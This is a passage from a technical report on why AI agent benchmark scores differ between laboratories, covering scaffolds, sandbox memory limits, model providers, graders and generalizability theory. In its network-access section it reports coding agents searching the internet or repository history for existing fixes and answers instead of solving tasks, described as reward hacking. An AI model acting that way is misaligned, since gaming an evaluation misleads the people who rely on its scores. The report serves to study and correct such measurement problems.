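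The last two rows come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which Kapoor and colleagues built to run many agents under common conditions. Their study covered 21,730 rollouts (attempts at single tasks) by nine models on nine benchmarks and cost about $40,000. Before the study, only two of those benchmarks had results for four or more of the models with the same scaffold.

HAL provides less evidence about scaffolds than its size suggests, because six of its nine benchmarks ended up with only one usable scaffold each. On τ-bench, a customer service test, a second scaffold's prompt included benchmark tasks as worked examples. The team discovered the leak in the logs after paying for the runs and discarded the results.

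On two benchmarks, the team compared a scaffold built for the task with a generalist one that uses the same tools and prompts everywhere. It ran the nine models in 12 configurations, some at two levels of reasoning effort. The task-specific scaffold scored higher in 11 of 12 comparisons on SWE-bench Verified Mini and 9 of 12 on CORE-Bench Hard. If the scaffolds were equally good and the comparisons independent, results at least that favourable would occur 0.3% and 7% of the time, respectively, so the CORE-Bench Hard result is weaker evidence. The generalist scaffold cost less in 20 of the 24 comparisons, so the gaps might have been smaller with equal spending.

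SWE-bench Verified Mini has only 50 tasks, but noise cannot explain gaps of 34 points. Even if each task had a 50% chance of being solved, two single runs would differ by more than 20 points only about 5% of the time.

### Comparisons that found little difference

METR, a group that measures how well AI performs long tasks, tested whether its own scaffolds were lowering models' scores. It scores a model by its time horizon, which is the human working time of tasks that the model completes in half its attempts. It compared Opus 4.5 in ReAct with Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, and GPT-5 in Triframe with GPT-5 in Codex.

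The scaffolds differ considerably. ReAct is a plain loop of action and result. Before each action in Triframe, one subagent gives advice, several propose actions, and several others rate the proposals. Codex is another simple loop, with a better file-editing tool, and Claude Code can start subagents when it needs them. Codex and Claude Code have much longer prompts than METR's scaffolds, and their developers optimized them for their own models.

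When METR repeatedly resampled the results, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant, though the second favored Triframe. Earlier trials with Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had also shown no major improvement from using Claude Code or Codex.

It is less clear how small a difference METR could have detected. A share near 50% can come from a precise comparison of two equal scaffolds or from a very noisy comparison of unequal ones. METR (2026) says in a separate note on limitations that time horizons are not precise. A member of METR, in a reply posted under *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, attributes the wide intervals largely to uncertainty about the task suite. Some of that uncertainty should cancel when two scaffolds attempt the same tasks, so the comparison may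 be more precise than the intervals for single models suggest.

METR also looked for failures unrelated to ability. It read transcripts from tasks where the products did much worse than its own scaffolds, found that the scoring code had rejected some correct answers for containing extra spaces or line breaks, and rescored them. Without that check, METR would have counted a formatting error as an effect of the scaffold.

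METR suggests that Claude Code and Codex gain little on its tasks because people usually use them interactively and check the agents' work. It also acknowledges that its versions of both products were rough and that GPT-5-Codex, a model made for Codex, might have done better in Codex than GPT-5.

There is less evidence on the effect of prompts alone. Epoch AI ran the open model gpt-oss with different prompts and temperatures on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. The difference was not significant and was no larger than Epoch saw when it repeated one setup. Developers' scores on this test also match independent ones, although evaluators use different prompt templates. A joint exercise between government institutes found no clear effect from changing prompts and tools.

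GPQA-Diamond needs one reply per question, and current reasoning models can usually follow any clear answer format. An agent prompt can affect more, including which tools the agent tries and when it stops. Epoch expects prompts to have larger effects on agent tasks, but its GPQA experiment cannot show how large.

### Whether all models move together

A scaffold that adds 5 points to every model changes the scores but leaves the ranking intact. A scaffold that helps one model and hurts another can reverse it. A laboratory can separate these effects by running several models in both scaffolds on the same tasks. For each model *m*, it calculates

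d_m = (mean score in scaffold B) − (mean score in scaffold A)

The average of the *d_m* is the shift shared by the models. Their spread around that average, beyond run-to-run noise, is the interaction between model and scaffold. Two models swap ranks when the difference between their *d_m* favours the lower-scoring model and is larger than the original gap in their scores.

Bjarnason and colleagues ran each configuration ten times on SWE-bench Verified. At the recommended temperatures, switching from nano-agent to R2E-Gym raised Qwen3-32B's score by 7.5 points and DeepSWE-preview's by 3.0, but lowered Devstral-2's by 28.6. The standard error of each difference is about 0.5 or 0.6 points, so run-to-run variation is too small to explain any of them. The average change, a fall of 6 points, is far from the change for any of the three models. The switch also cut Devstral-2's lead over DeepSWE-preview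 from 32.1 points to 0.5.

Interactions take more runs to detect than simple effects. The difference between two *d_m* combines four mean scores instead of two, which doubles its variance. With the same significance level and power as before, the requirement becomes

K ≥ 4 × (2.8 σ_r / Δ)²

runs of each combination, where Δ is the difference to be detected. If σ_r is 1.5 points, a 3-point scaffold effect on one model takes four runs in each scaffold, while a 3-point difference between two models' effects takes eight runs of each combination.

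Another comparison on τ-bench was too small to separate the effect of the scaffold from noise. Zhang and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o in the benchmark's four scaffolds, with one attempt at each of 15 tasks per combination. Changing the scaffold moved a model's score by up to 0.267, and GPT-4o tied with Sonnet in one scaffold but came last in another. But 0.267 is only four tasks out of 15, and the researchers estimated that the noise from a single attempt was about as large as the spread between scaffolds.

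None of the τ-bench differences was statistically significant. The scaffold accounted for 2.9% of the variance in results and the model for 0.8%, and Zhang and colleagues ranked the two influences accordingly. These figures are weak support even for that ranking, because in 180 attempts four equivalent scaffolds could be expected to account for up to about 1.7% of the variance by chance alone, and three equivalent models for up to about 1.1%.

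HAL's larger dataset gives better evidence of changes in how models rank. On Online Mind2Web, a test of website navigation, Claude models did better with the Browser-Use scaffold and OpenAI models with SeeAct. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed later HAL results for 18 models in *Just a Wrapper? How Much Do Scaffolds Matter?* and found that scaffolds explained more of the variation than models did. They also found that "rising-tide" changes, which help nearly every model, were about as common as "turbulent" ones, which help some and hurt others.

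On ScienceAgentBench, a data analysis benchmark, models were consistently more accurate and cheaper to run with the specialized scaffold than with HAL's generalist one. On GAIA, switching between the two kinds of scaffold changed how the models ranked. Gundlach and colleagues compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. For GAIA it was 0.17, so about 58% of pairs of models kept their order. The ranking on SciCode stayed mostly the same.

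Noise also lowers Kendall's τ, because models with similar scores can swap places between two runs of the same scaffold. A laboratory should first calculate τ between two such runs. The τ between different scaffolds is evidence that the scaffold changed the ranking only if it is lower than this same-scaffold value.

### What separates large effects from small ones

Many of the large gaps occurred where one of the two scaffolds withheld or mishandled something the task required. ARC-AGI-3's Standard setup discarded reasoning that GPT-6 Astra could have reused. HAL's generalist scaffold lacked the code-editing interface that SWE-agent provides. METR's comparison had no such contrast, since all four scaffolds let the agent act, see the result and continue. The budgets were also large, and METR corrected the formatting failures it found. Once a scaffold provides the basics a task requires, extra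 planning and subagents may add little to the score.

This explanation fits the evidence, but these comparisons cannot confirm it because most changed many components at once. Gundlach and colleagues say their data cannot separate the contributions of tools, memory and prompts.

The strength of the model may also affect how much the scaffold matters. Epoch AI finds that scaffolds matter more for weaker models, and on ComtradeBench only the weaker models did worse without the scaffold's help. But GPT-6 Astra, which topped the ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard, still lost at least 36 points at every effort level on the Standard setup. Strong models can retry on their own if the scaffold doesn't do it for them, but they can't recover reasoning that the scaffold has deleted.

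Gundlach and colleagues speculate that developers train models inside their own products, so that model and product improve together. If so, a model should do better in its own developer's scaffold. Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code on CORE-Bench Hard, but METR found no such advantage for Opus 4.5. The two studies used different tasks and compared Claude Code with different scaffolds, so both may be right. Testing the idea would require running several developers' models in each developer's scaffold, enough times to detect an interaction between model and scaffold.

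## Estimating the effect of the sandbox, the model provider and the grader

Two laboratories that use the same scaffold can still report different scores, because they may run the agent in different sandboxes, get the model's replies from different providers and check the results with different versions of the grader. Epoch AI considers the sandbox a smaller influence than the scaffold unless the sandbox is broken. It considers the provider the largest influence, especially for models with public weights.

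### Memory limits

When Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 on its own cluster, its scores did not match the official leaderboard, and up to 6% of tasks failed because of errors in the sandbox containers. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* traces the mismatch to how each setup enforced the benchmark's memory specification.

A container has a guaranteed memory allocation, which the machine reserves for it, and a kill threshold, the memory use at which the machine shuts it down. Suppose a task specifies 2 GB and a compiler briefly needs 2.1 GB. If a laboratory has set both values to 2 GB, the machine shuts down the container and the attempt ends, but if another has guaranteed 2 GB and set the threshold at 6 GB, the attempt continues. Both laboratories could truthfully report that they followed the specification. Anthropic had set the two values equal, while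 the leaderboard's sandbox provider tolerated brief excesses.

In February 2026, Anthropic ran the benchmark under six resource settings, with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks, to measure the effect of the settings. At the tightest setting (1x), the specified resources were both the guaranteed amount and the limit. The most generous setting had no cap. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% at 1x to 2.1% at three times the specification (3x) and 0.5% without a cap. The score rose by 6 percentage points between 1x and no cap (p < 0.01).

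Most of that rise came above 3x. Between 1x and 3x, the error rate fell by 3.7 points, but the score did not change significantly (p = 0.40) because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Between 3x and no cap, the error rate fell by only 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4. Even if every avoided crash had become a pass, more than 2 points of that increase would remain unexplained.

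Anthropic attributes this to approaches that work only with plenty of memory. In one task, fitting a Bayesian network, some models begin by installing many data science packages. Under a tight memory limit, the container runs out before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and need far less memory. Headroom up to about 3x therefore mainly makes the test more stable. Beyond that, extra headroom makes some tasks easier, and it helps some models more than others.

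The multiple of three comes from Terminal-Bench 2.0 and may not hold for other benchmarks. On 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten attempts at each, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points, because those tasks need fewer resources. Anthropic saw an effect in the same direction with its other models but has not rigorously tested other developers' models. It advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the configurations are documented and match.

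Sometimes a laboratory cannot get a sandbox to work at all. Epoch AI notes that, because of infrastructure problems, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks when it evaluated o3 and o4-mini. An agent that passed 334 of those 477 tasks would score 70.0% if the laboratory left out the missing tasks and 66.8% if it counted them as failures.

### The repair of Terminal-Bench 2.0

More memory does not help if the task itself is faulty. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) audited all 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, which had already gone through human review and attempts to exploit it before release. One AI agent collected evidence from task files, earlier attempts and user complaints. A second classified the defects and proposed repairs, and a third challenged those findings and ran the reference solution to see whether it still passed. Human maintainers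 made the final decisions, which was necessary because only 57% of the tasks the workflow flagged were eventually repaired.

The audit found defects in 28 tasks, some with more than one kind. In 16 tasks, the tests did not match the instructions. For example, one grader required the agent to leave a database file unchanged byte for byte, which was not in the instructions. Changes in outside software affected 12 tasks, and 8 had faults in the environment, mostly too little memory or time. The repaired benchmark is Terminal-Bench 2.1.

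Buchanan and colleagues then ran 19 combinations of model and scaffold on both versions. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code gained the most, 12 points. The published pass rates for the 28 tasks imply an average gain of about 4 points over the whole benchmark. Most of that gain came from five tasks, whose pass rates rose from at most 15% to more than 50%, largely because the old tests had rejected valid solutions. The two weakest systems scored slightly lower after the repairs, since most of the repaired tasks were hard and they rarely solved them.

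The ranking hardly changed. Spearman's ρ, a rank correlation that equals 1 when two rankings are identical, was 0.958 (95% confidence interval 0.881 to 0.979). With 19 systems, that corresponds to a typical move of one or two places, and the largest move was three. This is reassuring for anyone who wants to know roughly which systems are best, but it is little help to two laboratories comparing scores, because the rank correlation can be almost perfect even when the scores differ by 12 points.

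The Chinese developer Z.ai had also released its own repaired set, Terminal-Bench 2.0 Verified, and reported that environment fixes alone raised Claude Opus 4.5 from 52.4% to 57.9%. One fix installed a system package whose absence had crashed Claude Code. Where instructions and tests did not match, Z.ai usually rewrote the instructions to say what the tests checked. Buchanan and colleagues more often relaxed the tests, arguing that describing the test gives away part of the solution. Laboratories that used different repaired sets therefore gave their agents tasks of different difficulty under nearly the same name.

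### Environments that drift

Changes in outside software affect even a laboratory that never changes its own setup. Terminal-Bench 2.0 came with fixed container images, but its tasks could still download packages and data from the internet. When a package was updated or a web page changed, a task that had worked at release could break. The Terminal-Bench (2026) release note lists nine tasks with changed dependencies, fewer than the 12 in the paper, so even the people who made the repairs did not classify every case the same way.

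Eight of the 12 tasks had no other defect. According to the published pass rates, repairing those eight lowered the benchmark's average score by about 0.4 points, which shows that drift can raise a score as well as lower it. Nearly half of the drop comes from one task, where a broken build had left the grader without a correct answer to compare with, so it passed outputs it should have rejected.

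These figures measure the repairs, not how far the score on an unrepaired benchmark moves from one month to the next. To measure that drift, a laboratory would have to repeat an old evaluation with a model whose weights have not changed. Running the reference solutions first is an easy check, but it only detects drift that breaks the reference solution or its test.

### Time limits and the recalibration of Terminal-Bench 4.0

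More than half of the failed attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1 ended because time ran out. The share was 68% in Claude Code and 18% in Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, though the two ran different models. Buchanan and colleagues found that at the standard time limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex than in Terminus-2, the benchmark's own simple scaffold, and GPT-5.4 mini about 30 points higher. When they raised the limits to as much as 32 times the original, the gap closed for GPT-5.4 and shrank to 5 points for GPT-5.4 mini, so most of the apparent difference in ability was due to speed.

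The speed of an attempt also depends on the provider. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, measured services that host open models and found that choosing among providers could make DeepSeek-V3.2's average output speed about 90% higher than on the developer's own service. Anthropic has noticed that pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because providers' response times do, but it has not measured the effect.

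Laboratories may also treat timed-out attempts differently. In the Terminal-Bench runs, the harness still graded the files the agent had left, and 11.8% of the timed-out attempts passed. A harness that automatically failed them would have produced lower scores.

For version 4.0, released in August 2026, the Terminal-Bench team used Anthropic's calibration method. It ran the tasks with far more time, processor capacity and memory than they were expected to need, then chose settings that would not affect the results. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit, which the strongest models rarely or never reach. Claude Sonnet 5, which used more than three times as many tokens as Claude Opus 5, still ran out of time occasionally. The team also repaired 19 tasks and removed 8, for reasons including model refusals and solutions available online.

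The version 2.1 repairs gave the reference solution at least 1.5 times the resources it needed but otherwise kept limits close to what the task authors intended, which favours agents that use fewer resources. Scores under the new limits instead measure what an agent can do when resources hardly matter.

Results for individual models changed considerably between Terminal-Bench 3.0 and 4.0. On Terminal-Bench's 3.0 leaderboard, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex was slightly ahead of Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code, by 34.4% to 33.8%. On the 4.0 leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, Fable 5 leads by 44.5% to 37.3%. New limits, repaired tasks and removed tasks all contributed, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of time. Because the versions differ this much, a Terminal-Bench score is ambiguous without a version number.

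### Network access

Many coding benchmarks use real bugs that somebody has already fixed, and many cybersecurity benchmarks use old competition problems with published walkthroughs. An agent with internet access may find the answer instead of working it out. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used language models to search its evaluation logs for such cases and checked the results by hand. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, it found that GPT-5 had looked up the solution in three of its successes and o3 in one. In 498 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, it found that o3 had twice read a newer version of the code that contained the fix. CAISI had also accidentally left a Cybench answer in a configuration file that agents could open.

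Those counts, published in late 2025, would hardly move a score. They are much too low for newer models. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, reports tests at Cursor, a company that makes a coding agent and its own model, Composer 2.5. Cursor reran two benchmarks after removing each repository's history and blocking all network access except to a list of package registries. On SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0% and Composer 2.5 from 74.7% to 54.0%, while the older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point. These are results for SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of tasks in several programming languages:

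| Model (reasoning effort) | Open setup | Restricted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (max) | 84.8% | 80.5% |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.0% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.8% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3% | 76.1% |

Composer 2.5 ranks third of these six models in the open setup and last in the restricted one, while Opus 4.6 rises from last to third. Two laboratories with different network rules would therefore get different rankings as well as different scores. Part of each drop in score may come from the restrictions also blocking legitimate help, such as online documentation. The size of the gap also depended on the prompt, because models looked for existing fixes more often when told to keep working without stopping.

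Evaluators have not settled on one rule for internet access. After its review, CAISI decided to run coding tasks offline and to allow package installation and selected websites for cybersecurity tasks. In Terminal-Bench 3.0, agents had open internet access but were told not to look for solutions. For Terminal-Bench 4.1, Artificial Analysis uses a model to read every passing attempt and gives zero to those that obtained the answer from an outside source (*Coding Agent Index Methodology*). Benchmark documentation often doesn't specify whether agents should have internet access. CAISI ran SWE-bench Verified with access, and discovered that other evaluators ran it offline only by reading the transcripts they had posted.

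### Providers that serve the same model differently

When a developer releases a model's weights, many companies can offer it, and a laboratory picks one. Epoch AI ran several open models through different providers on GPQA-Diamond, keeping everything else constant and averaging four runs. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that, for GLM-4.6, the best of 15 providers scored about 80% and the worst below 40%.

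Some of that gap reflects availability. Epoch retried each failed request up to three times before marking the answer wrong, so providers that rejected requests under heavy load scored poorly. For its published scores, Epoch normally retries until the request succeeds. Other providers cut replies short or enforced a lower output limit than they advertised. OpenRouter, a service that relays requests to providers, did not send one of them the correct reasoning effort, so gpt-oss-120b scored the same there at all three effort levels. Newer models did worse than established ones, which is a problem for evaluators because they usually want to test a model as soon as it is released.

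A laboratory can estimate a provider's effect by comparing its scores with those from a copy of the model that the laboratory hosts itself. Artificial Analysis (2026) ran the official weights in the configuration their developers recommend and used the scores as a reference for commercial services. On a set of 500 tool-calling questions, its own deployment of gpt-oss-120b scored 37% and some services only 22%, because providers format and parse tool calls differently. For GLM-5.2, the services with the tightest output limits scored half the reference or less on difficult science questions. But most services for DeepSeek V4 Pro were statistically indistinguishable from the reference. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* gives a date for every result because providers keep changing their software.

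The request format affects scores even when the provider stays the same. Epoch cites a report by the developer MiniMax that its model scored 23 points higher on τ-bench through MiniMax's own interface than through the standard one that most providers imitate. OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from using its newer interface.

Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, investigated after many complaints about poor benchmark scores. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes a significant portion of the complaints to users' wrong sampling settings, but also reports widespread differences between Moonshot's own service and other providers. Moonshot now enforces the temperature for the reasoning mode on its own service and publishes tests that other providers can use to check theirs.

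Quantization, a commonly suspected cause of score differences, has had a small or inconsistent effect on agents' final scores. It stores a model's weights with fewer bits, which saves memory and often makes the model faster. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks (2026)* compared five quantized versions of Qwen models with their 16-bit originals. For four of them, the number of successful runs differed from the original's by at most one. The fifth, an 8-bit version, succeeded in four more runs than its original on the harder tasks, but two of those four finished in time only because it generated 41.5 tokens per second instead of 23.3. On six easier tasks, it succeeded in 13 of 18 runs, compared with 17 for the original.

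An agent's behaviour can also change while its score stays the same. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that coding agents with 4-bit weights can keep their accuracy while using tools differently and failing in different ways. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) found that tool-call errors can increase while the score on a customer service benchmark stays flat. Those errors may not affect the score if the scaffold lets the agent recover from them, but a tight step limit could turn them into failed tasks.

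Providers also offer different context lengths for the same model. *You don't need long context* (2026) tested five open models with a scaffold that condensed their history whenever it approached a set limit. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, all five scored lower on SWE-bench Verified than with their full history, but two kept their scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1. A provider that cuts off a long history instead of condensing it would probably lower scores more.

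### Graders

A faulty test script makes two laboratories disagree when only one repairs it or switches to a newer version. The disagreement could be large, because OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. Some tests reject correct solutions because they require details that the task does not mention, and others check so little that incomplete solutions pass.

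Reviewers did not fully agree on which SWE-bench Pro tasks were broken. OpenAI's review by AI agents and a researcher identified 200 (27.4%), while a group of software engineers identified 249 (34.1%). They differed most over tests that check too little, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of tasks and the agents and researcher in 4.1%. Two laboratories that each removed the broken tasks would probably end up with different task lists.

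Regrading measures the grader's effect directly because the agent's work stays fixed. Terminal-Bench now saves the files an agent produces and tests them in a separate container, so a laboratory can apply a new grader without running the agent again. Artificial Analysis did this when version 4.1 changed the test scripts but not the tasks. Some results changed only because the same test script can give different results on the same files, and in those cases Artificial Analysis kept the old result.

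Language-model judges vary more visibly. *Beyond Leaderboards* (Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues, 2026), a study of database migration, found that a model judge changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items at temperature zero. Rules for combining verdicts can magnify such changes. In SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA, a set of questions about code, an answer passes only if it meets every criterion, and each question has about ten. If the judge wrongly rejected each criterion 2% of the time, independently, 18% of fully correct answers to a ten-criterion question would fail.

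Artificial Analysis takes five votes on each criterion in that test, which would almost eliminate random errors of this size. It also reworded 127 of the 1,306 criteria to get more consistent verdicts. But voting does not correct for a judge model that is consistently too strict, and two laboratories with different judge models can each get perfectly repeatable verdicts and still disagree. They could measure the disagreement by having both judges mark the same saved answers.

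Simulated users are harder to isolate. In benchmarks such as τ-bench, a second language model plays the customer, and what it says affects everything the agent does next, so a laboratory cannot swap that model afterwards and regrade the same run. Epoch AI says the choice of this model can have a sizable effect but gives no figure. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* kept the simulated customer on one model at full precision while it quantized the agent. In Epoch's provider test on τ-bench, GLM-4.6 played both agent and customer through the same provider, so a fault in the service could lower the score through either role.

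## Deciding whether the score describes the model or the system

Suppose two laboratories report SWE-bench Pro scores for Claude Opus 4.5, one from SEAL and one from Claude Code, and the Claude Code score is 9.5 points higher. Whether the laboratories disagree depends on what they wanted to measure. The gap is error if both wanted to score the model alone, but both scores can be correct if they wanted to score two products that contain the same model.

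The choice between model and system also changes what the terms in Y_ij = μ + L_i + E_ij stand for. When laboratories measure models, the scaffold's effect is part of L_i, the laboratory's deviation from the general mean μ. When they measure systems, each system has its own μ, which includes the scaffold's effect. A coordinator therefore has to choose before anyone runs a test.

### Three aims

Someone who plans to build a product around a model, or who wants to track progress in AI, needs a ranking of models. That ranking should hold in scaffolds that nobody tested, so any change in a model's rank caused by the scaffold counts as error. Laboratories can reduce that error by averaging over several scaffolds, or they can use a single scaffold and claim only that the ranking holds for that one.

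A company choosing between Claude Code and Codex needs a ranking of deployable systems. It is buying the scaffold along with the model, so the scores should reflect differences between scaffolds. Two laboratories that run the same version of the same system should still get the same score, apart from run-to-run variation.

Safety evaluators often want to know the most a model can do, because a dangerous ability matters even if it appears in only one scaffold, and an average over scaffolds would hide it. A low score may then mean that the laboratory did too little elicitation, the work of adjusting prompts, tools and settings so that a model shows what it can do. The highest score found is only a lower bound on what the model can do, since somebody may build a better scaffold later. METR found that Claude Code and Codex were not significantly better than its own scaffolds, which is some reassurance,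 but only about the scaffolds it tried.

When a laboratory picks the scaffold with the highest score, that score is partly due to luck. If five scaffolds are equally good and σ_r is 3 points, the best of five single runs will be about 3.5 points too high on average. The laboratory can remove this bias by running the winning scaffold again and reporting only the new runs.

A developer's own scaffold does not reliably give its model the highest score. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested five models in four general scaffolds on three benchmarks, and also tested Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code and GPT-6 Astra in Codex. Claude scored highest in Claude Code on two benchmarks, but scored higher in OpenHands on the third. GPT did not score highest in Codex on any benchmark. The gaps were at most 8 points and each task had only one scored run, so some of them may be due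 to chance.

### The argument over one standard scaffold

Zhu and colleagues argue that laboratories should compare models in one fixed scaffold. They liken it to a wind tunnel, which keeps the air the same for every wing, though it does not reproduce real flight. Their standard would fix how the scaffold calls the model, stores its history and parses its tool calls, while each benchmark would keep its own tasks and tools. They suggest smolagents, an open-source agent library, as the reference.

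They also argue that a standard would not slow down innovation, because it would apply only to comparisons of models and products could keep changing. They reject Claude Code and Codex as standards because each developer tunes its product for its own models, so a rival model's score would partly measure how well it works with a design meant for another model. To keep the standard from going out of date, they propose numbering its versions and comparing scores only within a version. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page shows why versions matter. Epoch significantly upgraded its scaffold for that benchmark in February 2026, so scores from before and after may not be comparable.

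The harder objection is that no scaffold suits all models equally. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* accepts a fixed scaffold as one valid design but recommends a factorial design, in which every model runs in several scaffolds, as the other. Its researchers ran three models in three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice per combination:

| Model | Minimal scaffold | Improved scaffold | Full scaffold |
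|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Each model came first in one scaffold. The researchers counted six ranking reversals in nine comparisons, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because a grid of this size can produce at most six and random rankings would average 4.5. If σ_r is about 3 points, as in the earlier invented list of 100 tasks, two models with two runs each must differ by about 6 points before chance is an unlikely explanation, and no two models in the same scaffold differed by more than 5.

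The researchers also report that scaffolds caused 7.8 times as much variance as models did. They deliberately chose models with similar scores and scaffolds that differed, so the ratio cannot be carried over to other comparisons.

Li and colleagues found a much larger interaction. On 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, Claude Opus 5 solved 36 in OpenHands and GPT-6 Astra solved 31. In PI, a scaffold with few features, Claude solved 19 and GPT solved 38. Even if every task were a coin toss, the difference between two runs would have a standard deviation of 5.6 tasks. Chance could explain Claude's lead of five tasks in OpenHands, but hardly GPT's lead of 19 in PI, so the gap between the models clearly depends on the scaffold.

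Judging by the logs, an ordinary design choice can favour one model. PI's command line has no default time limit, and 34 runs on two of the benchmarks got stuck on a final command that never returned. GPT set its own time limits on most commands. OpenHands stops an agent that repeats the same failing action, and this rule ended 55 runs. In 48 of those, Kimi K3 had kept sending an edit command without the required content. A laboratory that adopted either scaffold as its standard would therefore help or hurt particular models, even though neither design choice looks biased.

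Other comparisons suggest that using a standard scaffold often lowers scores only slightly. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* found differences of 0 to 8 points between scaffolds with the same model, and only the largest was distinguishable from zero. In *Harness-Bench*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 general work tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest mean score in six of the seven scaffolds. Lower rankings depended more on the scaffold. Kimi-K3, for example, ranked ninth in Claude Code and tied for third in OpenCode.

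Yao and colleagues also compared using one scaffold for all models with choosing a scaffold for each model. They chose the scaffolds on one set of tasks and tested them on another. Choosing separately changed the mean score by no more than 0.14 points but raised the share of tasks with full credit by 2.5 to 2.7 points. How much a shared scaffold lowers scores therefore depends partly on how the benchmark scores unfinished work.

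A standard scaffold must also leave decisions to the model. Zhang and colleagues, who found that the scaffold handled most of the task in ComtradeBench, say a score measures the model only if the model makes every decision that the benchmark is meant to test. If the scaffold makes some of those decisions, evaluators can hand them back to the model or relabel the score as the system's performance.

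### Generalizability theory

How well a ranking from one scaffold carries over to others depends on how large the model–scaffold interaction is compared with the differences between the models. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 for behavioural tests, provides a way to calculate this. A student's exam mark similarly depends on the student, which questions come up and who marks them.

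For agents, the calculation starts from the chance that a model passes a task in a particular scaffold. Statisticians usually convert this chance, *p*, to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), because effects can then be added without pushing *p* below 0 or above 1. A 50% chance is 0 on this scale, 73% is 1 and 88% is 2. The log-odds are then a sum:

general level + task + model + scaffold + task–model + task–scaffold + model–scaffold

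The "task" term captures how easy a task is across all models and scaffolds, and the "model" term captures how good a model is across all tasks and scaffolds. The paired terms are interactions. For example, the model–scaffold term is positive when a model does better in a scaffold than the model's average and the scaffold's average would predict. The variance of each term across tasks, models or scaffolds is called a variance component.

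If every model runs on the same *n_i* tasks in the same *n_a* scaffolds, the reliability of the model ranking is

σ²_M / (σ²_M + σ²_IM/n_i + σ²_MA/n_a + σ²_res/(n_i n_a))

- σ²_M is the variance between models, which is what the ranking is meant to show.
- σ²_IM is the task–model interaction. Some models are unusually good at some tasks, and this averages out as tasks are added.
- σ²_MA is the model–scaffold interaction. It averages out only over scaffolds, so extra tasks do nothing to reduce it.
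- σ²_res is the residual, which covers chance in a single attempt and any effect specific to one combination of task, model and scaffold. Every additional attempt reduces its share.

Reliability is the share of the variance between the models' observed averages that comes from lasting differences between the models. It ranges from 0 to 1.

The formula leaves out task difficulty and the scaffold's general effect because they shift all models' scores equally and so don't change their order. The interaction can be large even when the general effect is small. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on safety questions, both directly and in three scaffolds. The type of scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variation in outcomes. But on questions that test whether a model flatters the user, a scaffold that splits the question among several model calls lowered Claude Opus 4.6's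 score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the four components are 1, 0.5, 1 and 3.29, in the order of the formula. The last figure is π²/3, the variance that a standard logistic model assigns to a single pass-or-fail result. A laboratory can afford 300 trials per model, where a trial is one attempt at one task in one scaffold:

| Tasks | Scaffolds | Calculation | Reliability |
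|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 1 / (1 + 0.002 + 1 + 0.011) | 0.50 |
| 150 | 2 | 1 / (1 + 0.003 + 0.5 + 0.011) | 0.66 |
| 50 | 6 | 1 / (1 + 0.010 + 0.167 + 0.011) | 0.84 |

With two scaffolds, even an unlimited number of tasks would raise the reliability only to 0.67, because the 0.5 from the model–scaffold interaction would remain. The formula does not account for the work of setting up each scaffold, which in practice limits how many scaffolds a laboratory can use.

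When the aim is to rank systems, the scaffold terms become part of the signal:

(σ²_M + σ²_A + σ²_MA) / (σ²_M + σ²_A + σ²_MA + (σ²_IM + σ²_IA + σ²_res)/n_i)

Here σ²_A is the variance between scaffolds and σ²_IA is the task–scaffold interaction. If these are 0.5 and 1 in the example, ranking the systems on 150 tasks has a reliability of 0.99, but ranking the models on the same tasks with two scaffolds has a reliability of only 0.66.

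### Reliability of current agent leaderboards

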